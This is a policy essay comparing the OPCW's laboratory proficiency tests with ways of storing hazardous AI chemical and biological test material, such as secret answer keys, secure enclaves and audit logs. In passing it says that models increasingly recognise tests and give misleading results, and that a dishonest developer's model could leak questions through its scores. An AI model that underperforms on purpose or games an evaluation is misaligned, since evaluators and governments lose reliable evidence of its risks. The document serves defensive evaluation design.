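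This gives busy laboratories a reason to help, but it weakens the record. Preparing samples or checking dozens of reports takes expertise, but it does not show that a laboratory can find an unknown chemical in 15 days. The South Korean and Spanish helpers had each received a B in their previous test. If either had taken the 58th test and missed one chemical, it would have had two B's in its last three grades and fallen below the standard. The OPCW's summary of the conditions for designation includes no limit on grades earned by helping. A limit of one such grade in any three would be reasonable.

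Different laboratories prepare the samples and evaluate the reports, so neither controls the whole test. The two laboratories often come from rival countries. For the 11th biomedical test, the OPCW chose Dstl to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results. Forensic Magazine reported that the same Chinese laboratory evaluated an earlier environmental test that Livermore took. A participant that suspects unfair treatment can object before the OPCW makes the grades final.

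A preparer could still tell another laboratory in its own country what to look for. This was not a concern in the 58th test, because neither South Korea nor Spain had a second laboratory taking part. China had two laboratories in the 10th biomedical test, so the OPCW has more reason to worry when a Chinese laboratory helps run a test. An evaluator is a smaller risk than a preparer if it learns what the samples contain only after everyone has submitted a report.

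The toxin trial had no such separation, since the OPCW Laboratory both prepared the samples and evaluated the reports. That is tolerable for a voluntary trial, particularly as the participants had agreed on the rules by consensus beforehand. An official test would be more credible with an outside evaluator.

### How far a pass carries over to a real investigation

An A grade is strong evidence that a laboratory can identify the test chemicals and support its findings under time pressure. But the laboratory knows when the test samples will arrive, so it can service its instruments and keep its best chemists free. Samples from an attack may arrive with little warning, after decaying for weeks.

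Adriaan Marais of the OPCW Laboratory told the Scientific Advisory Board in April 2025 that designated laboratories have analysed real samples more often since 2013. He stressed that the tests need to reflect what real cases require. According to the OPCW, the tests may include toxins and the chemicals that states added to Schedule 1 in 2019. A laboratory that passes could still miss a poison it had no reason to expect, such as epibatidine.

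The grades also don't measure whether a laboratory can work out where a chemical came from. Between 2015 and 2023 the OPCW routinely included an optional, ungraded sample for chemical forensics, but participation declined from 2020 until the exercise was no longer viable. The OPCW has since planned a new exercise, Icarus, in which laboratories will try to match samples under realistic conditions.

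A proficiency test also cannot establish that a laboratory will be honest. Both Russian laboratories in the 58th test got an A, but another government might still doubt what they would report about an attack blamed on Russia. The OPCW reduces this risk by using at least two laboratories in different countries. The control samples it may send with real ones also help, because a laboratory that cannot tell which are which risks being caught if it leaves out a chemical it has found.

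## How hazardous AI test material is kept today

The OPCW can publish the answers to its proficiency tests because each test uses new samples. People who test AI systems usually want to reuse their questions on next year's models to compare results, and some of the answers would be dangerous if malicious people got them. They therefore publish only milder questions, share tests privately with developers, or leave the most sensitive questions with governments.

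### What an evaluation leaves behind

In the simplest evaluations, an examiner asks a model multiple-choice questions and compares its choices with an answer key. In harder ones, the examiner sets open-ended tasks and may need a grading guide that lists what a good answer must contain. In BioLP-Bench, for example, a model has to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). In some evaluations, volunteers plan something with a model's help, and the examiner compares their plans with those of volunteers who worked without it.

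Some of this material would help a wrongdoer much more than the rest. A rough ranking, starting with the least helpful, is:

| Material | What a wrongdoer could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Scores | Which model is most capable, but no technical content |
| Questions | Hints about which problems experts consider important |
| Answer key | Correct facts that experts have checked, usually without the steps that connect them |
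| Unmarked outputs and transcripts | Possibly detailed instructions, with errors the reader may not notice; sometimes also wording that got past a model's safeguards |
| Grading guide for a long task | The essential steps, the common mistakes and the omissions that matter |
| Outputs with an expert's marks | Detailed instructions, together with an expert's judgement of which parts are right |

The order may differ for a particular test. A question that describes a problem in detail can reveal more than a one-word answer. A multiple-choice question contains its answer, so a reader without the key only has to rule out the other options.

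An answer is more dangerous once experts have checked it. The published structures of the Novichoks contradicted each other, which left a would-be poisoner unsure which to trust. An answer key removes that kind of doubt. A grading guide can also identify mistakes that a chemist would otherwise discover only by failing in the laboratory.

Outputs are harder to control than questions because nobody can review them before the test. The OPCW's working group on AI describes a widely cited study in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The researchers did this to prepare for a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory. They wrote in 2022 that they could easily erase the molecules, but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

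Outputs also accumulate. If an examiner asks 20 models the same 100 questions ten times each, the answer key has 100 entries, but there are 20,000 answers to store or destroy.

### Secrecy to prevent harm and secrecy to prevent cheating

Examiners keep many harmless tests secret too. If the questions are on the internet, a developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score will partly measure memorization.

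Suppose a model really knows a share *k* of the answers to a test with four options per question, and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 70%. If it has also memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions it would otherwise have guessed, it should score 77.5%. Someone who corrected that score for guessing, but was unaware of the memorisation, would conclude that the model knew 70% of the material.

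FutureHouse, a research organisation, published about 80% of the questions in LAB-Bench, its test of skills used in biology research, and kept the rest private as a partial safeguard. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before. Other examiners put a unique string of characters in their files so that AI developers can find and exclude them from training data. This helps an honest developer avoid training on the questions by mistake, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading them.

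An examiner worried only about cheating mainly has to keep the questions from developers, and can publish them once the test is retired. Questions that would help someone make a weapon have to stay secret even after that. A developer may be a safe place to keep them, since its staff can be trusted not to hurt anyone with them, even if they might be tempted to use them to raise a score. An examiner can also repair a test that developers have seen by writing new questions, but nothing can undo the leak of a dangerous answer.

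### Public tests made from safer questions

The best-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. According to the report on Amazon's model, more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies developed it. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and a further set on cybersecurity.

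The questions cover knowledge that a weapon-maker would need first, that is closely related to making a weapon, or that forms one component of it. The developers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, explains that specialists wrote the questions and at least two experts from different organisations checked them.

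Anyone can repeat the test because its questions and answers are public. Beam's developer used a fixed version of all 408 chemistry questions and a free program that runs such tests. For each question, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, takes the most likely one as the model's choice, and compares it with the answer key. The model writes no explanations, so the test produces no instructions that would need to be locked away.

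Pure guessing should get 102 of the 408 questions right. If a model scores 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 408) ≈ 0.02

which gives a margin of about four percentage points either way. A gap of two points between models could easily be due to the choice of questions.

The difference between a high score and a dangerous capability matters more. Beam's developer acknowledges that the test does not measure whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation or can combine what it knows to complete a task with many steps. A model might know every fact in the test and still be unable to rescue a failed experiment. The test relies on the assumption that models that know the milder facts tend to know the dangerous ones too, and someone has to check this with unpublished questions.

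Many models also score well now. The report on Amazon's model gives leading systems scores of 40% to 90% on tests of hazardous knowledge, depending on the subject and difficulty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, also uses the chemistry questions. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post by osint4cbrne, the paper's warning threshold is 43.3%, the score of human experts. If those experts guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 24% of the answers, probably because few chemists are familiar with every subject in the test. Exceeding their score is therefore weak evidence that a model could do an expert's work.

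Developers can also use WMDP for "unlearning", which means training a model to do worse on hazardous subjects while trying to preserve its other abilities. If a developer uses the same questions to guide the unlearning and to measure the result, a low score may show only that the model has lost those particular answers. Unlike cheating, which raises scores, this lowers them, and it is more worrying because it makes the model look safer than it is.

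Other public tests ask whether a model refuses harmful requests. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has over 30,000 samples. The main public chemistry tests compare as follows:

| Test | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry part | 408 multiple-choice questions | Knowledge related to chemical weapons and explosives |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety part | 675 multiple-choice questions | Knowledge of toxicity and chemical safety |
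| SOSBench (2025) | 3,000 requests in six sciences, including chemistry | Whether the model gives harmful help |
| ChemSafetyBench | More than 30,000 samples | Answers about the properties and legality of chemicals, and responses to requests for synthesis |

A refusal test can be public because it contains only dangerous requests, not answers. The examiner has to recognise that a model has complied, which usually takes less knowledge than writing the correct answer. But even if the requests are public, a model that complies with 40% of 3,000 of them leaves 1,200 potentially harmful replies on the examiner's computer.

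Refusals are also little evidence of what a model can do, because it may be capable of a task but refuse to help until a user finds wording that gets past its safeguards. Examiners measuring capability therefore often test a version with weaker safeguards, which produces more hazardous outputs.

The title of a newer test, *SciHazard* (2026), mentions "decomposed harm scoring", meaning that it scores harm in parts instead of giving a single verdict. This makes sense because an answer that only names a chemical is much less harmful than a complete procedure. However, detailed scoring can create a security risk, because a grading guide that separates useful details from useless ones is itself worth stealing.

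### Private tests shared with developers

In April 2025 SecureBio, an American non-profit organisation, and its collaborators announced the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has more than 300 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many of which experts learn to solve through practice. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

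SecureBio keeps its test questions private and lets developers use them by arrangement. OpenAI's 2025 reports on its models, for example, included results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The public gets a paper that describes the method and the scores. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent harm, because they concern skills that could be misused. It also helps prevent cheating, so SecureBio can reuse them.

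An outside examiner can usually keep the answer key to itself, but hiding the questions from the developer is harder. If the model runs on the developer's computers, every question passes through them. The examiner then relies on the developer's promise to delete the questions, or at least not to train on them. As with a copied spectrum, the examiner cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored the plans against a detailed guide. Volunteers who could use the model averaged 63%, while those with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25%.

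Anthropic published the scores and a description of the trial, but not the plans or the scoring guide. Withholding them was clearly right, because a high-scoring plan and the guide that explains its score belong at the dangerous end of the ranking. But outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the plans were scored on the right things. They have to trust Anthropic's report on its own product, unless it lets an independent examiner see the material.

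### Tests that governments keep

Governments have an advantage over most companies and charities in keeping hazardous test material, because they already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and laws against disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models. In May 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it reported that several models could answer more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

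The Institute published overall results and used colours instead of the models' names. Its experts kept the questions. A reader could learn that models had reached a certain level, but not which model to use or what to ask it.

Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for risks related to nuclear weapons. The NNSA keeps the sensitive information to itself and gives Anthropic only general performance measures and advice on safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 system card does not include the results.

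In August 2025 Anthropic described how it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that company staff could see without having access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and tested the filter on them. The filter caught about 95% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms.

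The list let the company make something useful without seeing the most sensitive material, although artificial conversations are probably easier to classify than real ones. The company also has to trust the government's verdict, which may be acceptable for an American company and an American agency. Another government would have less reason to accept a result without seeing the questions or answers.

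### What national institutes have tested together

Several countries have set up institutes like Britain's, and in November 2024 they launched an international network. The institutes have tested models together to learn whether different institutes get the same results. Differences in translation, software settings or grading can change a score even when everyone uses the same questions. In July 2025 the network reported on its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

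The American and British institutes have also jointly tested models before release. Their late 2024 reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model covered biology. The published American biology results used LAB-Bench, whose questions are mostly public and fairly harmless.

Joint testing has therefore shown that institutes can agree on a method and compare results. It is much weaker evidence that they could share hazardous questions, because the public accounts do not describe a shared store of questions about chemical or biological weapons. An institute can take part by running a public test on its own computers, without trusting the others with anything dangerous.

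### Does testing biology tell us about chemistry?

Much of the private testing concerns biology. According to osint4cbrne, OpenAI puts biological and chemical capability in one category and uses biological tests to judge whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card that it was not running its own chemical tests because it prioritized biological risks.

The blog also claims that the OPCW's report on AI criticised this practice, but the report's findings and recommendations contain no such criticism. They come closest where the OPCW's working group suggests adapting tests of biological design tools for tools that plan chemical synthesis, but the group doesn't criticise examiners for neglecting chemistry. The commentary the blog cites as support is from November 2025, before the report's date of 3 March 2026 given in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional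 documents*.

The criticism may be right even though the OPCW did not make it. A model could improve at planning chemical reactions without improving at virology, and the two fields use different materials and equipment. Biology may still deserve priority because an infectious disease can spread beyond the people an attacker first exposes. Using biological tests as a substitute also means fewer people have to write answer keys about nerve agents. Examiners can reasonably begin with public chemistry tests and create more hazardous ones only if a model does well on those.

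The blog proposes a different kind of chemistry test, which would measure whether a model can help an analyst find a weapons programme in customs records, satellite images and other public information. It could use public cases, so it would need little or no hazardous material. But confirmed programmes are rare, and a score based on a few cases is imprecise. If a model got eight cases out of ten right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Examiners would also need many realistic invented cases, and would have to make sure these did not teach a wrongdoer how to avoid detection.

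### What the OPCW's advisers recommend for data

The OPCW working group's advice on data is mainly about the OPCW's own files, such as the declarations that governments submit. The group did not set out rules for AI test material, but much of its advice would suit any sensitive collection.

The group recommends role-based access, which gives people permission to see a file because of their job. Someone who changes jobs should lose that permission. The group also wants regular audits and records of each file's provenance (where it came from and how people have changed it). For declarations, the OPCW's advisers want a log of who processed each document, who approved the result and who has looked at it since. The computers should be "air-gapped" (physically separate from the internet and other outside networks).

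Digital signatures would help users detect tampering. The keeper uses a secret key to calculate a signature from a file's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single answer in a signed answer key, the check fails. This would matter for an AI test because a few altered answers could make a dangerous model look harmless. But a signature does not stop someone from copying the file, and a log may only identify the culprit afterwards.

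The advisers also want each dataset to have a named owner, with authority over its use, and a "steward" who knows the subject and looks after the data day to day. This is sensible, since a computer specialist may not recognise which chemical details are dangerous. Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The report states that good data management can cut the time needed to prepare data for AI by about 75%. That figure comes from financial services, and the group took it from Precisely, a company that sells data management software. The case for access controls and audits does not depend on it.

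The group also proposes a central repository of anonymised datasets, open to all States Parties, for developing and checking AI tools related to the Convention. States would contribute data voluntarily. The repository could be useful for measured or predicted spectra.

Giving states access to anonymised data would be a poor model for handling hazardous test material. Anonymising a dataset protects the secrets of the companies or governments it came from by removing their names, but a production method is just as dangerous without a name attached. The report warns that some states have inadequate rules for protecting sensitive data, or none; those states would also have access.

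Suppose each of 193 states had a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.86

With three holders, the chance of a leak would be about 3%. The 1% chance per holder is invented, and real leaks would not be independent, but the number of copies matters even if every holder is fairly careful.

### Has the OPCW acted on this advice?

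It is unclear whether the OPCW has begun work on the repository. The proposal is in the body of the report, not among its 16 numbered recommendations, so governments could accept all 16 without agreeing to the repository. The OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation of the group's work, describes the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and States Parties.

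The Scientific Advisory Board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026. The OPCW Director-General has answered the Board's reports in writing before, including in 2025. Governments have shown general interest. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called for states to update verification in light of new technology, including through the Convention's 2028 review conference. Neither statement commits anyone to building a repository.

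There also seems to be no formal proposal for the OPCW to hold AI test material. In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) urged governments to take "proactive measures" against AI-driven threats. None of the working group's 16 recommendations gives the OPCW custody of test questions or answers.

The group suggests that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry. The OPCW could help write such standards without keeping any tests. But to judge whether a particular developer's chemical tests were good enough, its staff would probably have to see at least some of the questions and the grading guide.

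## Which arrangements would work for an international AI test custodian

The OPCW designed its arrangements for spectra and vials. Some of them would suit a custodian of hazardous AI tests almost unchanged, but others would be dangerous. No such custodian exists, so judgements about what would carry over are inferences from chemical practice, except on a few points that engineers have tried in pilot projects.

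### The chemical arrangements one at a time

Review by several experts works for the Central Analytical Database because specialists can judge a spectrum without handling the agent or learning how to make it. Experts can also check an AI test's answer key at a desk, but they learn the answers by doing so. A custodian could limit how much each reviewer learns by dividing up the questions. If 15 reviewers split 300 questions evenly, with three checking each question, each reviewer sees 60, or a fifth of the test.

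Political approval would need a bigger change. States Parties can ask the OPCW for the data behind a proposed entry, but a custodian could not offer governments the same right. Governments could instead approve the subjects the tests cover, the reviewers' qualifications and the grading method.

Certified versions would carry over very well. A custodian can publish a hash of a test in advance. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. An arbitrator who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that it is the same test. The custodian should hash the whole file together with a long random string. Separate hashes of the answers would be unsafe, because an outsider could hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matched.

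New versions would have to appear more often than the OPCW's, which come out about once a year. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

OPCW inspectors take only a subset of the database on site, and an AI examiner should likewise use no more questions than a decision requires. Using fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a model gets about half the answers right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 60 questions and about 6 with 240. Selecting questions at random makes it harder to prepare for the next test, because two random draws of 60 from a store of 500 would have only about seven questions in common.

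The requirement for the inspected party's consent is harder to copy. A government can refuse the use of data on non-scheduled chemicals, but inspectors can still look for the scheduled ones. A developer with a similar veto could remove the subjects in which its model was most dangerous, and AI tests have no agreed core set of subjects that would remain. It would be better to ask the developer to agree to how the test runs and what information leaves the site. If the developer refused a subject, the custodian should publish the refusal.

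For now, a custodian would need the developer's consent for any testing. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the OPCW cannot compel a private company to submit its evaluations for outside review.

The OPCW publishes the answers to its proficiency tests afterwards. A custodian could not safely do this for the most hazardous AI tests, because some of the answers would still be dangerous. Publishing them would also spoil the questions for reuse, even if developers were careful. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data.

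Keeping the answers secret removes the detailed feedback that helps a chemical laboratory correct its mistakes. A developer can manage with less detail, since it mainly needs to know which areas of chemistry its model is too helpful in.

The Convention's rule limiting toxic chemicals to permitted purposes would carry over. The custodian could allow people to use its material for testing models and safeguards, and forbid them to train models on it or pass it on. But it couldn't check compliance as the OPCW does, by comparing the quantity of a chemical with its stated purpose, because a file looks the same whatever its holder intends to do with it. The custodian would therefore have to control where people use the material.

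### Why a spectrum can travel and an answer key should not

Each extra copy of the Central Analytical Database helps a laboratory identify more chemicals but is of little use to a wrongdoer who has no sample to measure, so distributing it widely does much good at little risk.

With an answer key, by contrast, the risk of sharing outweighs the benefit. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs only the test result, not the answers. An institute with its own copy of the key could run its own tests, but few countries could make use of one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A key to difficult practical questions may also help someone get past mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them from making a weapon.

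The danger may be smaller than this suggests. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* says it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to make such weapons. The UN panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but says the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Some answer keys contain only information found in textbooks. This supports grading each item separately, but it is a poor argument for releasing them all, because a custodian can relax the rules for an item later but cannot recall one it has released.

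Secrecy will also achieve less if models that anyone can download learn to answer the same questions, though someone with an expert's answer key could still confirm which of a model's answers were right. A custodian could test its items on downloadable models every year and relax the rules for items whose answers people can easily confirm from public sources.

Some AI material does resemble a spectrum. The OPCW's advisers on AI want indicators of AI misuse that the OPCW would share with States Parties. A list of warning signs helps a company or a police force notice an attempt to make a weapon, although a careful wrongdoer could also learn from it what to avoid. Such a list should circulate much more widely than an answer key, even if both concern the same nerve agent.

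### What to count when nobody can weigh the material

A chemical facility can detect a theft of nerve agent by comparing its stock with its records. This check does not work for an AI test custodian, because neither copying a file nor using a test question reduces the stock.

The custodian can cap the number of items it releases, people it admits and sites that hold copies. These caps are the nearest equivalents of a gram limit, but they are weaker. A laboratory has to make or obtain more of a chemical to exceed its limit, whereas one properly admitted person with a hidden camera could copy a whole test without exceeding any cap. The number of items is also a poor measure of harm, because one grading guide may be more useful to a wrongdoer than 500 multiple-choice questions, so each grade of material would need its own caps.

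The cap on sites is probably the most valuable. The leak calculation for a repository open to 193 states works for any number of holders, *N*, and any yearly risk per holder, *p*. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With an assumed risk of 1% a year for each holder, this gives:

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|
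| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 193, one for each State Party to the Convention | 86% | Almost 100% |

Even five careful holders are quite likely to leak something over ten years, which is a reason to destroy material that nobody needs.

The assumption that leaks are independent leaves out the effect of shared weaknesses. If all 193 holders used the same faulty software, they might all leak at once or not at all, and the chance of a leak in a year could be as low as 1%. If their leaks tended to fall in different years, the chance could approach 100%. With five holders the range is only 1% to 5%, so the table's figure for five holders is close to the worst case.

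The formula also gives every holder the same risk, but an attacker would look first for the holders most likely to leak. If three of the 193 each had a 30% chance of leaking in a given year, those three alone would bring the chance of a leak that year to 66%.

### How a custodian could work

The custodian would begin by grading its material. Developers already do something similar. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, divides chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities and private tests of high-risk abilities. A custodian could attach rules to three such grades:

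| Grade | Material | Who may read it | On retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Milder questions, testing methods, warning signs of misuse | Anyone | Stays public |
| Controlled | Unpublished questions about skills with both peaceful and harmful uses | Approved examiners, at the secure site | Published if reviewers find it harmless |
| Restricted | Questions close to weapons production, their answer keys and grading guides, and all new model outputs | Named reviewers and graders, at the secure site | Destroyed or sealed |

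New outputs stay in the restricted grade until someone has reviewed them.

The secure site would need guarded rooms for the reviewers and graders, with no phones or outside network. It would also need a computer on which a developer's secret model could answer the custodian's secret questions. One option is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory with keys the computer's owner cannot read. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed hash of the software it has loaded, so that outsiders can check what is running.

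Trask and colleagues tested this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose inner workings are secret. Their procedure is roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The developer and the examiner each ask for the attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that their programs will fit together.
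4. The developer uploads the model and the examiner uploads the questions, both encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
6. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have chosen to receive it.

In the main trial, the questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Some concerned chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent organisation, acted as examiner. In a second trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions.

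The pilot shows that the method can work, but it would not satisfy a suspicious government. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. The examiners also could not inspect all of Google's code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. An international custodian should use its own computers, or those of a company with no stake in the result, and have someone else verify the attestation.

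AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so the answers left the enclave. For restricted material, graders should work inside the secure site, and only the result should leave.

Releasing only a score greatly limits what can escape. A dishonest developer might build a model that encodes part of a question in its score. But a score from 0 to 80 has 81 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 81, or about 6.3, bits, which is less than one typed character. Twenty separate scores, each from 0 to 4, could carry about 46 bits, or about six characters. A single written answer, if released, could contain a whole question. These limits hold only if nothing else, such as the time the test takes, reveals information.

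Retirement rules would stop the stock from growing indefinitely. The custodian could retire a question after a fixed number of uses, once most new models answer it correctly, or immediately if someone may have copied it. A few older questions would have to stay in use so that examiners could compare this year's models with last year's.

The last part of the design is an audit trail. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which an enclave signs a statement linking a result to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the grading program. The statement then goes into a public log, where readers can confirm which model took which test without seeing either. The custodian would also need a private log of who entered the site and which items they opened. If each entry included a hash of the one before, an auditor could tell if someone had removed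 an entry.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and several governments want to know whether it could help an amateur correct mistakes in dangerous chemical work. The custodian has 500 restricted questions on the subject. The details of this example are invented.

The parties first agree on a threshold of 50%, the average score of human experts on these questions. They also agree that the model passes or fails only if its score's whole margin of error lies on one side of the threshold. A program draws 80 questions at random, and the custodian publishes their combined hash.

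The company and the custodian check the attestation and upload their files. The model answers each question five times, producing 400 answers. Two graders from different countries mark them separately in the secure room, and a third settles disagreements. A question counts as correct if at least three of its five answers are right.

The model gets 52 of the 80 questions right, or 65%. The standard error is

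√(0.65 × 0.35 / 80) ≈ 0.053

so the margin is about ten percentage points, and the true figure probably lies between 55% and 75%. The whole range is above 50%, and the model has crossed the threshold. If it had got 44 right, the range would have been about 44% to 66%, and the custodian would have had to call the result unclear or draw more questions under a rule agreed beforehand.

The examiners also test an older model that has averaged 30% on such questions. It gets 26 of the 80 right, or 32.5%, which suggests that the questions and grading were about as hard as usual.

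The custodian publishes the two scores, the margin of error, the threshold and the hashes of the model and the test. The company also learns which broad subjects its model did best in, so it can strengthen its safeguards there. The governments do not receive any of the questions or answers.

The company has 60 days to appeal. If it appealed, a new pair of graders would mark the same answers. It does not appeal, so the staff destroy the 400 answers while two witnesses watch. The log shows that 9 people entered the site (the limit is 12), opened 80 questions and exported none, but it cannot show what they remember.

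A score below the threshold would have been weaker evidence. According to the UN panel, leading models are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. The hash proves that the company submitted the model it named, but not that the model performed as well as it could.

### Proposals for AI bodies modelled on the OPCW

Most published proposals call for much more than a custodian. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 33 arms control treaties and found that agreements among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, compared with 5% for agreements between two. They propose a new organisation structured like the OPCW. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspect sites where something looked unusual. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country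 with a powerful ally.

They also explain where the comparison fails. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same computers can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. They argue that the Convention's procedures have lasted because chemical weapons have hardly changed, which is somewhat overstated, since states had to amend Schedule 1 to cover the Novichoks. They also compare pay. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be a smaller problem for a custodian, which would need many chemists and biologists but fewer AI engineers.

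Other proposals borrow different parts of the regime:

- If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article III*, part of a draft treaty, would create a new international AI agency and cites the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares control of AI computing power with the OPCW's control of the ingredients for chemical weapons.
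- *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the OPCW and UN bodies could help develop common tests for chemical and biological risks from AI.

The third idea is the closest to a custodian, because a common test would need somewhere to keep its dangerous answers.

The IAEA is a more popular model than the OPCW, though states modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues. Gabriel Accascina, in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026), points out that Britain and the United States already test leading models, and asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. A custodian that published results would answer part of his complaint. Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, the head of the OPCW during the Salisbury investigation, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global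 risks before and must now do the same for AI.

Twenty-two political leaders called for mandatory safety testing in September 2026 and asked UN members to explore a new institution for standards and verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). At the UN Security Council, the American official Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a custodian that neither country joined would have few important models to test.

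Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a rival design, a standards body backed by the US government and funded by AI companies. Developers would initially share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how the body would make Chinese companies take part. Such a body could be a good custodian for American developers, but other governments would have the same reasons to doubt its results as those of any national institute. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* instead proposes the UN's civil aviation agency as a model, because AI, like flying, is already part of everyday life.

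Critics doubt that states would accept or obey a powerful agency. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but that tougher measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Others object to the goal itself, including Dodge and Hochberg in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

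*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It also warns that some verification problems may have no technical solution.

These criticisms mostly concern limits on AI development. A custodian would only report what a model could do, without limiting anyone's research, so states might accept it more readily. But Wasil's example still applies, because a custodian could not make anyone act on a bad result.

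### What developers and governments would object to

Developers would worry about their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside examiner has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep a test secret.

Their pilot is the best reply, because the examiners tested Google's model without being able to read its weights. Cost need not be a major obstacle either. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in an enclave without a graphics chip, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. But newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main burden.

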